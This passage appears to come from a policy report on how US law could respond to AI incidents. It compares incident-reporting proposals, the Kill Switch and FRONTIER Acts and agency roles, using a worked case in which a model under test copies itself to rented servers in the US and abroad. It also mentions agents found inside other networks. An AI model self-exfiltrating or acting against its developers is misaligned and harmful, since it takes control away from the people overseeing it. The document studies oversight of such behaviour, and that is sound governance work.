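The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants mandatory incident reporting and points to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced on 25 June, before the intrusion. CNAS also wants the law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information to explicitly cover models acting against their developers' intentions. It treats CAISI as the government's main source of expertise and cites proposals to raise CAISI's budget to between $59 million and $100 million a year, but does not suggest that CAISI should command a response.

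Both institutes would extend Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework to internal models. The White House could do this quickly. If the framework had already covered internal models, agencies might have known something about OpenAI's research model before July. These proposals would mostly give the government better information, but officials would still have no authority to withdraw a model or delay its return.

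### How much power, and in whose hands?

Supporters of compulsory powers deny that the powers would slow developers down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in Lieu's announcement, arguing that customers will trust companies that can control their agents. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but it's only a prediction. The burden on developers would also depend on how often the government used the powers. A duty to be *able* to stop a model should be a small burden for a well-run developer, but frequent orders based on weak evidence could be a large one.

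The effect on disclosure is harder to judge. A developer that finds its agent in someone else's network can often legally stay silent, while one that reports it may face subpoenas and lawsuits. A federal duty to report would make silence riskier, but it would not help with incidents the developer hasn't found. It could also discourage developers from looking for them, and Anthropic found its three breaches only because it chose to look.

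The bills partly address this. Under the Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure would count in a company's favour when Homeland Security set a penalty, and public records laws would not apply to what the company submitted. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed outside assessors access to the largest developers' records at any time, so a company could not keep a problem hidden by not looking for it. The risk of deterring disclosure is a good reason to keep penalties light for developers that report promptly, but not to leave reporting voluntary.

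Whether security agencies or civilian experts should lead depends on the decision being made. The FBI is best placed to investigate an insider, and intelligence agencies can help if a foreign government may be involved. Neither has special knowledge of how a model will behave after a change to its safeguards.

The civilian candidates also have drawbacks. CISA is short of staff and of expertise in models, while Commerce has the experts but also promotes the industry. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticised the Commerce Secretary in November for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a data centre company that allegedly helped China obtain restricted chips. The Kill Switch Act offers a compromise in which Homeland Security decides after consulting Commerce. This would be reasonable if CAISI's view reached the Homeland Security Secretary in time. Moving the criminal investigation away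 from the FBI would achieve little, since the missing decisions are about the model.

### The designs applied to a self-copying model

The table applies each design to the worked case above, in which a model under test copies itself to rented servers in the United States and abroad.

| Design | First day | Withdrawing the model from customers | Dealing with the copies | Running the model again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
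| Playbook under PPD-41 | Developer knows whom to call; CAISI joins the Cyber UCG | Agencies advise; developer decides | Cloud companies help voluntarily, or the FBI gets a warrant | Developer decides after hearing advice |
| New line of effort | Model lead works alongside the FBI | Lead recommends; developer decides | As above, but the lead judges when the search is complete | Lead recommends; developer decides |
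| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer has 15 days to report | Homeland Security can order it, unless the testing exclusion applies | Order binds the developer, not the cloud companies | No test for lifting the order |
| Ortega's regime | Developer reports within 24 hours | Agency coordinates; unclear whether it can order a shutdown | Agency coordinates the companies involved | Agency can require better safeguards but has no stated veto |
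| Independent investigator | No role | No role | Later establishes how the copies spread | Findings may come too late |

The Kill Switch Act has the clearest answer on the second day, when the developer must decide whether to stop serving customers. But the developer's lawyers could argue that the copying took place during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The government could reply that a copy running on rented servers is no longer part of any test, and that the bill lists a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of lost control. It is uncertain which side a court would take. The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion for loss of control, but Commerce would first have to find that the escaped model threatened a catastrophe.

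Under any of these designs, the United States would still need another government's help or a cloud company's cooperation to reach servers abroad. The exchange that Covino and colleagues propose might help most here, because a large cloud company could search its own data centres in several countries without waiting for a court in each one. But a small foreign company outside the exchange could still be hosting a copy.
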